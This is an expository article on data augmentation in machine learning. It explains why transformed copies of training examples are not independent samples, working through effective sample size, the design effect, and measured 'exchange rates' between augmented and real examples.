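# Data augmentation and generalisation: how far transformed copies of training examples act as more data

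## Training samples, label-preserving transformations and the i.i.d. assumption

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on randomly altered copies of its training examples, either alongside the originals or in their place. Engineers use it most with images, which they usually shift, rotate, mirror, crop or recolour, but also with speech and text. It often raises a model's accuracy on new inputs, much as a larger training set would. Making the copies takes almost no time or money, whereas collecting and labelling real examples takes both, so it is useful to know how far copies can replace new examples.

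### One picture and its copies

CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs, 32 pixels on each side, with 50,000 training pictures in ten classes such as cat, bird and truck. Suppose someone has only 1,000 of these pictures, including one of a cat facing left, labelled "cat". Shifting that picture two pixels to the right removes two columns from one edge and leaves two blank ones at the other. Rotating it by ten degrees gives nearly every pixel a new value, blended from neighbouring pixels. Flipping it makes the cat face right. These are quite different inputs to a program that compares images pixel by pixel, but the correct label is still "cat" each time. *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) says of the first case that "a slightly translated cat is still a cat". Nobody has to look at the new pictures to know their labels.

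An original example is an input with its label, drawn from the real data distribution, and n is the number of such examples. An augmented copy is an original example after one random transformation of its input, with the label unchanged. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) write it as (T(x), y), where T is the transformation, x the input and y the label. This definition excludes methods that blend two pictures and their labels. "Data augmentation" also has an older, unrelated meaning in Bayesian statistics, where it refers to introducing latent variables to make a computation easier.

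A transformation is label-preserving if it doesn't change an example's correct label. Whether it does depends on the task. For example, an image of a cat rotated by 180 degrees still shows a cat, but a 6 rotated the same way becomes a 9.

In a small experiment, Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, with random flips, and with random crops and flips together. They repeated the experiment 15 times. Augmentation raised test accuracy, and it helped most when they halved the training set.

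### Risk, the generalisation gap and independence

A model's loss on an example is a number for how wrong its output is; in the simplest case it is 0 for the correct class and 1 for any other. The empirical risk is the average loss over the n training examples. The expected risk is the average loss over everything the data source could produce:

empirical risk = (1/n) × [loss on example 1 + … + loss on example n]

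expected risk = E[loss on a new example]

generalisation gap = expected risk − empirical risk

A model that misclassifies 2% of its training pictures and 14% of new ones has a gap of 12 percentage points. Nobody can compute the expected risk exactly, because that would require every picture the source might produce. Practitioners estimate it on a held-out test set. Theorists try to bound the gap using what they know about the training set and the model.

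Nearly all such bounds assume that the training examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none carries information about the others. Real datasets can violate this assumption even before augmentation. MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits, draws partly on the writing of 500 people, and two sevens by the same person resemble each other more than two sevens by different people. Its builders therefore put digits from 250 of these writers in the training set and digits from the other 250 in the test set.

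What independence buys is clearest in an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Fix one model before looking at the data, and let its loss always lie between 0 and 1. The probability that its empirical and expected risks differ by more than ε is then at most 2exp(−2nε²), a form that Columbia University's *Generalization theory* (2023), a set of lecture slides, gives for classification errors. Call the acceptable probability of failure δ, set it equal to that expression and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

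generalisation gap ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.043. If the model errs on 10% of the sample, its true error rate is below roughly 14.3%, unless the sample is among the 5% of draws for which the bound can fail. With 10,000 examples the margin shrinks to about 0.014, which is only about three times smaller because n is under a square root.

The proof needs independence at one step. Let Zᵢ be the loss on example i minus the expected loss. The aim is to show that the sum of the Zᵢ rarely exceeds nε.

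1. Take any positive number s and consider the exponential of s times the sum. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a nonnegative quantity can far exceed its own mean, bounds the probability by exp(−snε) times the expected value of this exponential.
2. The exponential of a sum is a product of n factors, one per example. For independent examples, the expected value of the product equals the product of the expected values. This is where the proof uses independence.
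3. Each factor has an expected value of at most exp(s²/8), because the losses span a range no wider than 1.
4. Multiply the n factors and choose s = 4ε. The result is exp(−2nε²), and the same argument for deviations in the other direction supplies the 2 in front.

If the examples depend on one another, step 2 does not hold in general, so the n in the exponent is no longer justified. An augmented copy depends on its original, so 1,000 photographs with nine copies each do not make n equal to 10,000. *RoboAug* (2026), which describes a way of multiplying the images used to train a robot, gives the ideal bound for the enlarged total but warns against treating that total as a number of independent samples. The precise theory of models whose inner layers stay frozen while only the last is trained had also covered only i.i.d. data, until *Characterizing the Generalization Error of Random Feature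 Regression with Arbitrary Data-Augmentation* (2026) extended it to augmented data.

### Why a trained model needs a further term

Training searches a large class of candidate models for one with a low loss on the training examples, rather than evaluating one fixed in advance, so that low loss is partly due to luck. A bound for a trained model therefore has to hold for every candidate at once, which adds a term that grows with the richness of the class.

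For a finite class, the bound adds the logarithm of the number of candidates to ln(2/δ) under the square root. With 1,000 examples and 2³² candidates, the number that 32 bits can distinguish, the margin grows from 0.043 to about 0.114.

Neural networks have too many possible settings for a plain count to be useful, so theorists often use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit noise. A coin flip assigns each training example +1 or −1, regardless of its content. The complexity is how closely the best-matching candidate's losses line up with these signs, averaged over many rounds of flips and many draws of the training set. It is high for a class that can match almost any pattern of signs and close to zero for one with few options. A standard bound puts the gap at no more than twice this quantity plus a term like Hoeffding's.

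For large networks, the resulting bound is often too large to be useful. Standard image networks can reach zero training error on CIFAR-10 even when every label is random, though their accuracy on new pictures is then no better than guessing. A bound that covers every function in such a flexible class guarantees little, so the networks' success on real labels needs another explanation.

### Groups, orbits and two ways of making copies

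Some sets of transformations are easier to analyse because they form a group. A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the combined effect of any two members, and an inverse that undoes each member. The mirror flip and doing nothing form a group of two, quarter-turns form a group of four, and rotations by any angle form an infinite group. The orbit of an example is the set of all copies the group can produce from it. A picture's orbit contains up to two pictures under flips, up to four under quarter-turns, and a continuum under all rotations.

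Plenty of everyday augmentations do not form a group. A crop throws pixels away, and no later transformation can restore them.

Chen and colleagues build their theory on groups and assume that a transformed example is exactly or nearly as probable as the original. This is a stronger condition than label preservation. For example, turning a photograph of a truck upside down preserves its label, but few photographs show upside-down trucks.

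The copies can be made before or during training. Offline augmentation makes and stores k copies of each original before training starts, which gives a fixed set of n originals and kn copies. Online augmentation draws a new transformation each time training reaches an example, uses the result once and discards it. After 100 passes through the data, one photograph may have contributed 100 different versions.

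Chen and colleagues write out the online procedure for stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a model in many small steps. Each step picks a small random batch of original examples, draws a random transformation for each, computes how the loss on the transformed batch would change with the model's parameters, and moves the parameters so as to lower it. On average, they show, these steps reduce the orbit-averaged loss:

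orbit-averaged loss on example i = average, over all transformations g in the group, of the loss on the copy g·xᵢ

Here xᵢ stands for the example together with its label. The training objective is the mean of this quantity over the n original examples. Online augmentation samples from the whole orbit, so it has no fixed k, and n is the only sample count in the objective.

### From handwritten characters to ImageNet

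The practice is older than modern deep learning. Chen and colleagues trace related ideas to Henry Baird, who in 1992 described a generator that produced randomly degraded versions of an image. In 1996 Yaeger, Lyon and Webb, in *Effective Training of a Neural Network Character Classifier for Word Recognition*, reported on the software that read hand-printed English on Apple's Newton, an early handheld computer. They randomly skewed, rotated and stretched the pen strokes, working on the recorded coordinates of the pen rather than on a finished image. They chose the amount of each distortion by cross-validation, which tests performance on data held back from training, and then looked at samples to check that the range was natural. They applied the distortions online, during training, and contrasted this with earlier work on speech that had replicated the training set using a small, fixed number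 of transformations.

In 1998, Yann LeCun and colleagues augmented MNIST offline. They had trained their network, LeNet-5, on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 digits, and the results suggested that more data would help. To test this, they added 540,000 randomly shifted, scaled, squeezed and sheared digits to the 60,000 originals. The error rate on 10,000 test digits fell from 0.95% to 0.8%, or about 15 fewer mistakes. They put the uncertainty in such figures at about 0.1 percentage points, so the gain was small but probably real. Extra training time cannot explain it, because they left the length of training unchanged and the network processed each of the 600,000 digits only about twice.

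Augmentation became prominent in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection. From each image of 256 by 256 pixels, they took random patches of 224 by 224 and the mirror images of those patches. They calculated that this made the training set 2,048 times larger (32 horizontal positions times 32 vertical positions times two for the flip), but called the resulting examples "highly inter-dependent". Two patches one pixel apart horizontally share 223 of their 224 columns, so they provide much less new information than two separate photographs would. The patches still helped. The researchers reported that without them the network overfitted badly, fitting its training pictures much better than new ones, and that they would have had to use a much smaller network.

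These early users gave different reasons for using augmentation. LeCun and colleagues wanted more data, while Yaeger and colleagues wrote that warping made their network insensitive to rotation and to a character's proportions. Geiping and colleagues add a third possible reason, the randomness that augmentation brings into training, and test all three as separate hypotheses. On the data view, augmented copies fill in parts of the distribution that the originals miss, and so partly substitute for more real examples. On the invariance view, the model gains by learning to give the same output for every version of a picture, so a model with that property built in should do just as well without the copies. On the regularisation view, random transformations act as noise that makes it harder for the model to fit chance features of its n examples and steers training towards solutions that perform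 better on new data.

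## Why copies of one example are not independent samples

Ten shifted copies of one cat photograph carry less information than photographs of ten different cats. How much less depends on whether augmentation breaks independence, identical distribution or both. The i.i.d. assumption requires both conditions, but augmentation can break either one without the other, and the consequences differ.

### Dependence and a shifted distribution

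Copies of one example are not independent because they share an original. Someone who has seen one copy of a cat photograph knows a lot about the next, which will show the same cat on the same sofa in the same light. The transformations are independent draws, so one copy reveals nothing more about another to someone who already has the original. Copies of different originals remain independent.

The copies are still identically distributed, because each comes from the same procedure of drawing an original and then drawing a transformation. Their distribution may differ from that of real photographs. If a photograph and its mirror image are equally probable, with cats facing left as often as right, for example, flipping leaves the distribution unchanged. Rotating photographs by ten degrees changes it, because most people hold a camera roughly level.

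Samples can be independent and still come from the wrong distribution. If each of n originals is replaced by one transformed copy, the copies are exactly as independent as the originals were. Flipped copies are n i.i.d. samples from the right distribution, so they are as useful as the originals, but rotated copies come from a different distribution. Hoeffding's inequality would still hold for a model fixed in advance, but it would bound the model's error rate on rotated photographs.

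Because copies of the same example are dependent, an average over copies fluctuates more than an average over the same number of separate examples. If the transformation changes the distribution, the average fluctuates around a different value. Suppose someone estimates the average brightness of CIFAR-10 pictures after shifting each one two pixels to the right and filling the gap with black. Two of the 32 columns are now black, so the estimate is about 6% too low, and using more copies or more originals will not correct it.

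### The covariance of augmented data

Huang, Orbanz and Austern (2022), in *Gaussian and Non-Gaussian Universality of Data Augmentation*, work out how the dependence affects statistical estimates. They start from n i.i.d. originals, draw k independent random transformations for each, and analyse the resulting nk copies without the originals. Earlier versions of the paper were titled *Data Augmentation in the Underparameterized and Overparameterized Regimes*.

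Let f be any function that turns a copy into a number, such as its brightness or the loss of a particular model on it. Write v for the variance of f on one copy and c for the covariance between its values on two copies of the same original. With two originals, A and B, and three copies of each, the covariances are:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | v | c | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
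| A2 | c | v | c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | c | c | v | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | v | c | c |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | c | v | c |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | c | c | v |

Each original example contributes one block, and every entry outside the blocks is zero. If f returns d numbers rather than one, v and c become d-by-d matrices, but the block pattern stays the same.

When n is large, the distribution of many estimates depends almost entirely on the mean and these blocks. Huang and colleagues prove their main theorem by replacing all k copies of one original with an artificial random vector that has the same mean and the same block of covariances, then repeating this for each original until no real data remain. The k copies have to be replaced together because only the originals are independent of each other. If the estimate is not too sensitive to any single original, its distribution hardly changes during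 these replacements. A transformation therefore affects how much such an estimate varies almost entirely through the mean, v and c.

### The effective sample size

The within-example correlation ρ is c divided by v. It is the correlation between the values of f on two copies of the same original, and with it the precision of an average follows in a few lines. Add up f over the k copies of one original. The variance of this sum contains k variances and k(k−1) covariances:

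variance of one original's sum = kv + k(k−1)ρv = kv × (1 + (k−1)ρ)

Sums from different originals are independent, so their variances add, which multiplies the expression by n. Turning the total into an average divides it by nk, and so divides its variance by the square of nk:

variance of the average = (v/(nk)) × (1 + (k−1)ρ)

An average over m independent samples with the same variance v would have variance v/m. The effective sample size is the m that makes the two equal:

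effective sample size = nk / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

If ρ is 0, the copies count in full and the answer is nk. If ρ is 1, the answer is n, however many copies there are. In between, the effective sample size grows with k but never passes n/ρ. For 1,000 originals it comes to:

| ρ | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | none |
| 0.2 | 1,667 | 3,571 | 4,808 | 5,000 |
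| 0.5 | 1,333 | 1,818 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 | 1,220 | 1,247 | 1,250 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

With ρ = 0.8, making 10,000 copies is equivalent to finding about 220 more photographs, and further copying cannot raise the equivalent above 250. With ρ = 0.2, it is equivalent to finding about 2,570 more.

The ceiling exists because copying averages out only part of the variance. For each original, imagine averaging f over every copy that the procedure could produce, which for a group means averaging over the orbit. These averages differ from one original to another, and those differences account for a share ρ of v. The remaining share, 1 − ρ, comes from differences among copies of the same original. The variance of the overall average can therefore also take this form:

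variance of the average = (v/n) × (ρ + (1−ρ)/k)

More copies shrink the term with k in it. Only more originals shrink the other one. (Since ρ is a share of the variance, it also can't be negative, as long as the transformations are independent draws.)

Suppose a fixed model misclassifies 10% of copies. If it gets one copy of a photograph wrong, the chance that it gets another copy of the same photograph wrong is 82% with ρ = 0.8 and 28% with ρ = 0.2, compared with 10% for a copy of an unrelated photograph. The standard error of the measured error rate, roughly the typical distance between the measurement and the true value, is 0.95 percentage points for 1,000 independent photographs. Using ten copies of each reduces it to 0.86 points if ρ is 0.8 and to 0.50 points if ρ is 0.2. Counting the copies as 10,000 independent samples would give 0.30 points, which is too low in both cases.

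### The design effect in survey sampling

Survey statisticians had the same problem decades earlier. To save on travel, interviewers often visit only some villages and question several households in each. Neighbours tend to resemble each other, so 20 households in one village are less informative than 20 scattered across the country. According to Kalton, Brick and Lê in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" for this loss in 1965. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan divided by its variance in a simple random sample of the same size. Dividing the number of interviews by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

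Lynn and Gabler quote Kish's expression for clusters of b observations each, 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within a cluster. This is the factor derived above, where originals correspond to villages and copies to households.

The formula suits augmentation better than it suits most surveys. Kish, Groves and Krotki (1976), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, point out that it is clearly defined for clusters of equal size and random sampling in two stages, whereas real surveys have unequal clusters, several stages and separate strata. Augmentation with a fixed k meets both conditions, because it draws an original at random and then draws k transformations of it at random.

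Correlations are probably much higher between augmented copies than between neighbours in a survey. Kish and colleagues computed the survey correlations for 30 to 40 variables in each of eight fertility surveys from five countries, and even strongly clustered variables had values of only about 0.1 to 0.2, since neighbours are still separate people. Two shifted copies of a photograph contain the same objects and nearly the same pixels, so for many functions ρ is likely to be much closer to 1.

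In education research, a trial may assign whole classes rather than individual students to a teaching method. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, a methodology guide, advises that the number of such clusters typically matters more than the number of people in each, because enlarging a cluster brings diminishing returns. Similarly, a new photograph typically adds more than another copy of an existing one. But a copy takes almost no effort to make, so even a small gain in precision may be worth having.

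### One data set, many effective sample sizes

An augmented data set has no single correlation, and so no single equivalent number of independent samples. The same problem arises in surveys. Kish and colleagues found that correlations within a single survey differed by factors of up to 100 between variables. In one of their examples, with clusters of 50 people, a variable with ρ = 0.10 has a design effect of 5.9, and one with ρ = 0.01 has a design effect of 1.49. A thousand interviews with the same people in the same villages are then equivalent to about 170 independent interviews for estimating the first variable and about 670 for the second.

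Augmented images behave in the same way. If we make ten copies of each of 1,000 photographs and flip each copy with probability one half, the distribution stays the same, provided that photographs and their mirror images are equally probable.

A flip doesn't change a picture's overall brightness, so all ten copies give the same value, ρ is 1, and the effective sample size for estimating average brightness is 1,000. PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* describes the equivalent situation in a survey, where perfect correlation within sites means that each site in effect supplies one observation, because the first observation at a site determines the rest.

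Flipping can change the brightness of the upper left quarter, because it moves the original's upper right quarter there. Suppose the brightnesses of these two quarters have a correlation of 0.6 across photographs. Averaging them then removes a fifth of the variance, so ρ is 0.8 and the effective sample size is about 1,220.

Another measurement, the brightness of the right half minus that of the left half, changes sign when the image is flipped. One copy's value gives the size of the next copy's value but not its sign, so the correlation between them is 0. The effective sample size is the full 10,000, with no ceiling, even though each original has at most two distinct copies. This is possible because the assumption of mirror symmetry already fixes the true average at zero, and the random signs bring the estimate towards it.

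The correlation therefore depends on the function as well as on the transformations and the data, and copies add no information about an invariant function. A model's loss is a function of the example that changes as the model learns, so its correlation can change too. Early in training, an image network may respond differently to a picture and its mirror image. If it learns to treat them alike, ρ for its loss rises to 1, and the copies no longer make the measured loss more precise. They may still have been useful, because they may be why the network learned to treat the two alike. The effective sample size describes only how precisely the data measure one function, so it doesn't show how much a model improves by training on them.

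The effective sample size also can't simply replace n, the number of original examples, in a generalisation bound for a trained model, because ρ, the correlation between losses on copies of the same example, differs between candidate models. If the class contains a model whose loss is the same on every copy, the effective sample size for that model is only n.

### When an augmented average becomes more precise

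The calculation so far compares copies with independent samples that have the same variance as the copies. In practice, the more useful comparison is with the unaltered originals. Huang and colleagues make it by repeating each original k times without change, which leaves the average as it was but gives both calculations the same number of inputs. They then divide the standard deviation without augmentation by the standard deviation with it, and call the ratio ϑ. Augmenting n originals produces a confidence interval as narrow as ϑ²n unaugmented ones would. In the notation used here,

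ϑ²n = (variance of f on an original / variance of f on a copy) × nk / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

If the transformations leave the data distribution unchanged, the first factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the effective sample size above. That size is at least n, so augmentation cannot make an average less precise in this case.

Exact invariance isn't necessary for an average, though. The second factor is at least n whatever the transformations, so it is enough for f to vary no more on copies than on originals. Huang and colleagues state this for averages and for estimators that are approximately linear, meaning that small changes in the data move the estimate roughly in proportion. An earlier version of their paper called the condition necessary as well as sufficient, but their formula doesn't support that, because the result depends on the whole product and a low correlation can make up for a higher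 variance.

Suppose f has variance 1 on the originals and 1.2 on the copies, with n = 1,000 originals and k = 10 copies of each. If the extra variance comes from independent noise added to each copy, the covariance between copies of the same original stays at 1. The variance of the average is then 2% higher than without augmentation, and the 10,000 copies are equivalent to about 980 originals. If the transformation instead changes each picture so much that the covariance falls to 0.6, the variance of the average is 34% lower than without augmentation, and the copies are equivalent to about 1,515 originals.

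These figures measure only precision, and a precise estimate can still be wrong. For example, a transformation that turned every photograph into the same grey square would reduce the variance to zero. Huang and colleagues therefore call augmentation beneficial only in the sense that the estimate converges faster, and note that it may also introduce a bias.

### Ridge regression and other non-linear estimators

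Most quantities that people estimate by training a model are not simple averages, and for these the guarantee can fail. Many can be written as a curved function of an average, and making the average steadier does not always make the function's value steadier.

Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a bell-shaped function, exp(−a²), where a is a suitably scaled average that is normally distributed around zero. If the standard deviation of a is 5, most values lie far out in the tails, where the function is close to zero, and the function's variance is about 0.08. If the standard deviation is 2, more values fall on the slopes of the bell and the variance rises to about 0.13. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance is only about 0.04. An augmentation that reduced the standard deviation of a from 5 to 2 would therefore make the average much more precise but increase the variance of the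 final estimate, exp(−a²).

Ridge regression, a more practical case, fits a linear relationship by least squares while penalising large coefficients. In one simulation, Huang and colleagues drew 200 pairs of inputs and responses. Each input was two normally distributed numbers with a correlation of 0.5, and each response was its input plus a little noise. They made 50 copies of each pair by "cropping", which here meant setting one randomly chosen coordinate to zero in both the input and the response. They then computed a simple average and a ridge estimate, with and without augmentation. Over 1,000 repetitions, augmentation narrowed the spread of the average but widened the spread of the ridge estimate. The data and transformations were the same for both, so the opposite effects came from the choice of estimator.

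Cropping changes the data distribution, however, and that probably explains part of the result. It halves the average squared value of each coordinate, and at smaller values a ridge coefficient responds more steeply to chance variation in the data. To find out whether invariance would prevent the problem, Huang and colleagues also analysed a case in which it holds exactly. There is one input V, the response equals the input with no noise, and the augmentation transforms both in the same way without altering their distribution. The correct coefficient is 1. If S is the average of the squared inputs over all copies, then

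ridge coefficient = S / (S + λ)

risk = E[V²] × λ² / (S + λ)²

Here the risk is the expected squared error on new data. S is an average, so augmentation can only reduce its variance. But the risk is a curved function of S and can't exceed E[V²], its value when S is zero. If S is usually close to zero and occasionally very large, the risk is near its maximum almost every time and varies little. Reducing the variance of S somewhat spreads the risk over the middle of its range, and the risk becomes stable only when S varies much less. In a simulation with λ and E[V²] both at 0.1 and 10,000 random seeds, the variance of the risk rose over part of the range as the covariance between copies fell.

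A further simulation cycled the coordinates of inputs and responses together, which again left the distribution unchanged. It used 50 pairs, much noisier responses and a strong penalty of λ = 9. This simulation and a version with cropping illustrate that augmentation can make a fitted coefficient less variable while making the risk more variable.

When risk is more variable, two training sets of the same size are more likely to produce models of different quality, though the risk is not necessarily higher. The problem under exact invariance should also shrink in many ordinary cases. If the number of dimensions stays fixed while n grows, S varies over an ever smaller range and the curve is nearly straight across it. Huang and colleagues show that the result for averages then also applies to smooth functions of averages. The problem is more of a concern when there are few originals, the estimator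 is strongly curved or there are many dimensions. In very high dimensions, a fixed number of copies can even produce a new peak in the prediction error.

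## The view that augmentation supplies extra data

A training set of photographs leaves out nearly all the photographs that its source could produce. On the view that augmentation supplies extra data, augmented copies substitute for some of the missing ones. Effective sample sizes can't show whether this view is right, because they don't measure how much a model learns.

### Vicinal risk minimisation

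In 2000, Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, developed a principle that Vladimir Vapnik had briefly introduced a year earlier. Minimising the average loss on n examples is the same as minimising the expected loss under a distribution that puts probability 1/n on each training example and zero on everything else. This is a very crude estimate of the real distribution. It implies that the cat photograph in the training set will turn up again pixel for pixel, and that the same photograph shifted by one pixel never will. Chapelle and colleagues replace each point with a small distribution around it, its vicinity, in which every input keeps the label of the original:

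vicinal risk = (1/n) × [average loss over the vicinity of example 1 + … + average loss over the vicinity of example n]

The vicinity of a training example can extend equally in all directions, as with small random changes to every pixel, or further in some directions than in others. With enough copies, adding shifted or rotated characters to a training set amounts to stretching each character's vicinity along those shifts and rotations. Online augmentation minimises the loss averaged over each example's orbit, which is a vicinal risk with the orbit as the vicinity.

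According to Chapelle and colleagues, performance on new data then depends on the quality of the estimated distribution and the size of the class of candidate models. If the class contains every possible function, minimising the ordinary training loss is useless, because a function that memorises the n labels and guesses everywhere else has zero loss. Minimising the vicinal risk can still work if the vicinities together come close to the real distribution. Good enough copies could therefore make up for an unrestricted model class, as a very large supply of real data might.

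In one experiment, they trained a linear classifier with round vicinities to tell handwritten 1s from other digits. With 500 training digits, its error rate was 2.79%. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, had an error rate of 3.34% with the same digits and 2.94% with 2,000. By that measure, adding vicinities helped more than adding 1,500 digits. But this support vector machine was a strict version that tolerates no training errors. On breast-cancer records, they also tested a version that allows some, and the advantage over it was small: 6.9% errors against 7.5% with 20 training examples, and 3.9% against 4.0% with 80.

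For linear regression, minimising the vicinal risk with round vicinities amounts to ridge regression, so it can also be interpreted as regularisation rather than as collecting more data. Chapelle and colleagues admitted that they did not fully understand the principle in theory, and Zhang, Hsieh and Tao later took up that problem in *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018).

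### When a few orbits cover the data set

A collection of 12 photographs taken from directly above might contain four each of a coin with a visible design, a key and a cup, differing only in the angle at which the object lies. Someone with just one photograph of each object could recreate the other nine by rotation, so the copies would supply exactly the data that the smaller collection lacked.

Zhu, An and Huang (2021) quantify this idea in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Model Invariance from a Data Perspective*. They define a distance between examples to which movement along an orbit adds nothing. A sample cover at resolution ε is a subset of the training set such that every training example lies within distance ε of some member. The sample covering number, N, is the size of the smallest such subset. In the toy case, if we ignore the slight blurring that rotation causes, N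 is 3 at ε = 0, while n is 12.

A model that is invariant to rotation must give the same output for all four photographs of the key, so its outputs on one photograph of each of the three objects determine its outputs on all 12. This makes it worse at fitting noise. A model that can give any output between −1 and 1 can match any 12 random signs, so its Rademacher complexity is 1. An invariant model can at best follow the majority sign for each object. The sum of four random signs has an average absolute value of 1.5, so the complexity falls to 3 × 1.5 / 12 = 0.375.

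For any class of invariant models with outputs between −B and B, Zhu and colleagues prove that

Rademacher complexity ≤ 24B × √(N/n)

The factor of 24 makes the bound very loose, allowing a complexity of 12 in the toy case. But the bound still shows how the ratio N/n matters. An invariant model can fit less noise when a smaller share of the training set is enough to cover the rest.

Real data sets rarely have such small covers. No two pictures in CIFAR-10 are rotated versions of each other, as Zhu and colleagues point out, so for rotation N equals n at ε = 0 and the bound is useless. They therefore allow ε to exceed zero and assume that the model is smooth, meaning that its outputs on two inputs differ by at most κ times the distance between them. Its output on any example then differs by at most κε from its output on some member of the cover. A larger ε allows a smaller cover but increases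 the error term.

They estimated covering numbers for several transformations and then trained ResNet-18 with each one. On CIFAR-10, cropping gave the smallest covering numbers and the most accurate models. With 100 training images per class, accuracy rose from 41.1% without augmentation to 44.2% with flips, 47.0% with rotations and 50.5% with crops. On ShapeNet, a collection of three-dimensional objects, changing the viewpoint gave the smallest covering number and raised accuracy from 67.8% to 78.1%.

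These rankings support the covering argument, but each compares only three or four transformations. The ShapeNet result is also a special case, because the new viewpoints came from a set of 24 rendered images of each object. A picture of the back of a chair contains details that no processing of the front view could supply, so the added views were new data. A small covering number is also not enough by itself, because a transformation that could fade any picture to plain grey would reduce N to 1 but make the labels meaningless. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend their measure only for transformations that preserve labels.

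### Exchange rates

Geiping and colleagues measured the value of augmentation as the number of extra real examples that would have raised accuracy by the same amount. They call this number the exchange rate.

The measurement requires a data set with plenty of real examples to spare. They used CINIC-10, a larger substitute for CIFAR-10 with the same ten classes. After removing duplicates and all CIFAR-10 pictures, they had 193,523 pictures for training and another 10,000 for testing. They trained ResNet-18 without augmentation on subsets of 13 sizes, from 1,000 to 192,000 pictures, and trained further models with augmentation. Every model received 60,000 training steps regardless of the size of its subset, so more data did not also mean longer training. To each set of results they fitted a power law:

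accuracy = a × x^(−c) + b

Here x is the number of original examples, and a, b and c are constants chosen to fit the results. If f_ref is the curve without augmentation and f_aug the curve with it, then

extra examples = f_ref⁻¹(f_aug(x)) − x

Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that augmented models reach 80% accuracy with 20,000 pictures, while unaugmented models need 50,000. The augmentation is then worth 30,000 extra examples. Suppose also that the unaugmented curve is so flat here that reaching 81% takes 70,000 pictures. If the augmented models had scored 81%, the augmentation would have been worth 50,000 extra examples. Where the unaugmented curve is flat, a small difference in accuracy therefore produces a large difference in the exchange rate.

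The strongest policy Geiping and colleagues plotted was TrivialAugment, which applies a change to geometry or colour chosen at random from 14 options. They combined it with random flips and crops. Its value peaked at 50,000 original examples, where it was worth about 100,000 extra ones, then fell quickly as the number of originals grew. Horizontal flips alone were worth less but kept helping up to about 350,000 originals, a figure that is extrapolated because fewer than 200,000 training pictures existed. Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to flipped pictures being less varied but more like real ones.

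They also give rates for 48,000 originals as multiples of that number. The last column converts them into extra examples:

| Online augmentation | Multiple of 48,000 | Extra examples |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.76 | −12,000 |
| Colour changes | 0.93 | −3,000 |
| Vertical flips | 1.25 | 12,000 |
| Horizontal flips | 1.88 | 42,000 |
| TrivialAugment alone | 2.12 | 54,000 |
| Random crops | 2.59 | 76,000 |
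| Horizontal flips and crops | 3.79 | 134,000 |
| TrivialAugment, flips and crops | 4.00 (extrapolated) | 144,000 |

The result for horizontal flips is probably the best evidence for the data view. Models trained on the 48,000 photographs and their mirror images, 96,000 distinct pictures in all, were as accurate as if they had trained on about 90,000 real photographs, so each mirror image was worth nearly nine tenths of a new photograph.

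The last row is higher than the 100,000 extra examples read from the curves at almost the same size. This is probably largely because the table uses straight lines between the measured accuracies rather than fitted power laws. The measurements also could not determine any value above 4.00, which corresponds to the largest reference set of 192,000 pictures.

### Width, architecture and data set

Geiping and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18, compared each version with an unaugmented network of the same width, and found that wider networks gained more from TrivialAugment. The convolutional networks PyramidNet and VGG had rates similar to ResNet's. Swin, a transformer with many features designed for images, gained much less, while the more general-purpose ConvMixer gained a lot.

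The ranking also depends on the transformation. After 640 passes through 48,000 pictures, random crops had the same effect as multiplying the data by 2.74 for ResNet-18, 2.62 for the much smaller ResNet-8 and 2.24 for VGG-11, but only 1.26 for a small ConvMixer.

Changing the data set can reverse the sign. Horizontal flips had a multiple of 0.40 on MNIST's digits and 0.16 on EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters, where a letter's mirror image is often not a letter. The rate also changes with the test set, even for a single trained model. Geiping and colleagues found that training length affected the size of the rates but not their general pattern, which also held for most of the other curve shapes they tried.

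### Newer rates for generated pictures and text

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated these measurements for flips, crops or TrivialAugment, so the 2022 figures remain the most direct available. *Equally Critical* (2025) cites them and finds that the effect of augmentation also depends on the training strategy, but it reports no new exchange rates. Other recent work has applied the same idea to different kinds of derived data.

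Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation*, trained an image generator on the same pictures as the classifier and measured how many generated pictures matched a given number of real ones. For CIFAR-10 they fitted this formula:

generated pictures / originals ≈ 0.88^(originals/5,000) × (2.53^(extra real pictures/originals) − 1)

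With 5,000 originals, matching 5,000 more real pictures takes about 6,700 generated ones, and matching 10,000 more takes about 23,800. Returns diminish much faster on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with more varied pictures. Starting from 26,000 originals, matching 13,000 more real pictures takes about 118,000 generated ones. The formulas are rough. Wang and colleagues conclude that generated pictures are always worth less than real ones, but their CIFAR-10 formula gives the opposite result for small additions.

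In face recognition, *AugGen* (2025) reports that adding about 600,000 generated images to a base of 160,000 improved a model as much as adding 110,000 real ones. That is between five and six generated images for each real one.

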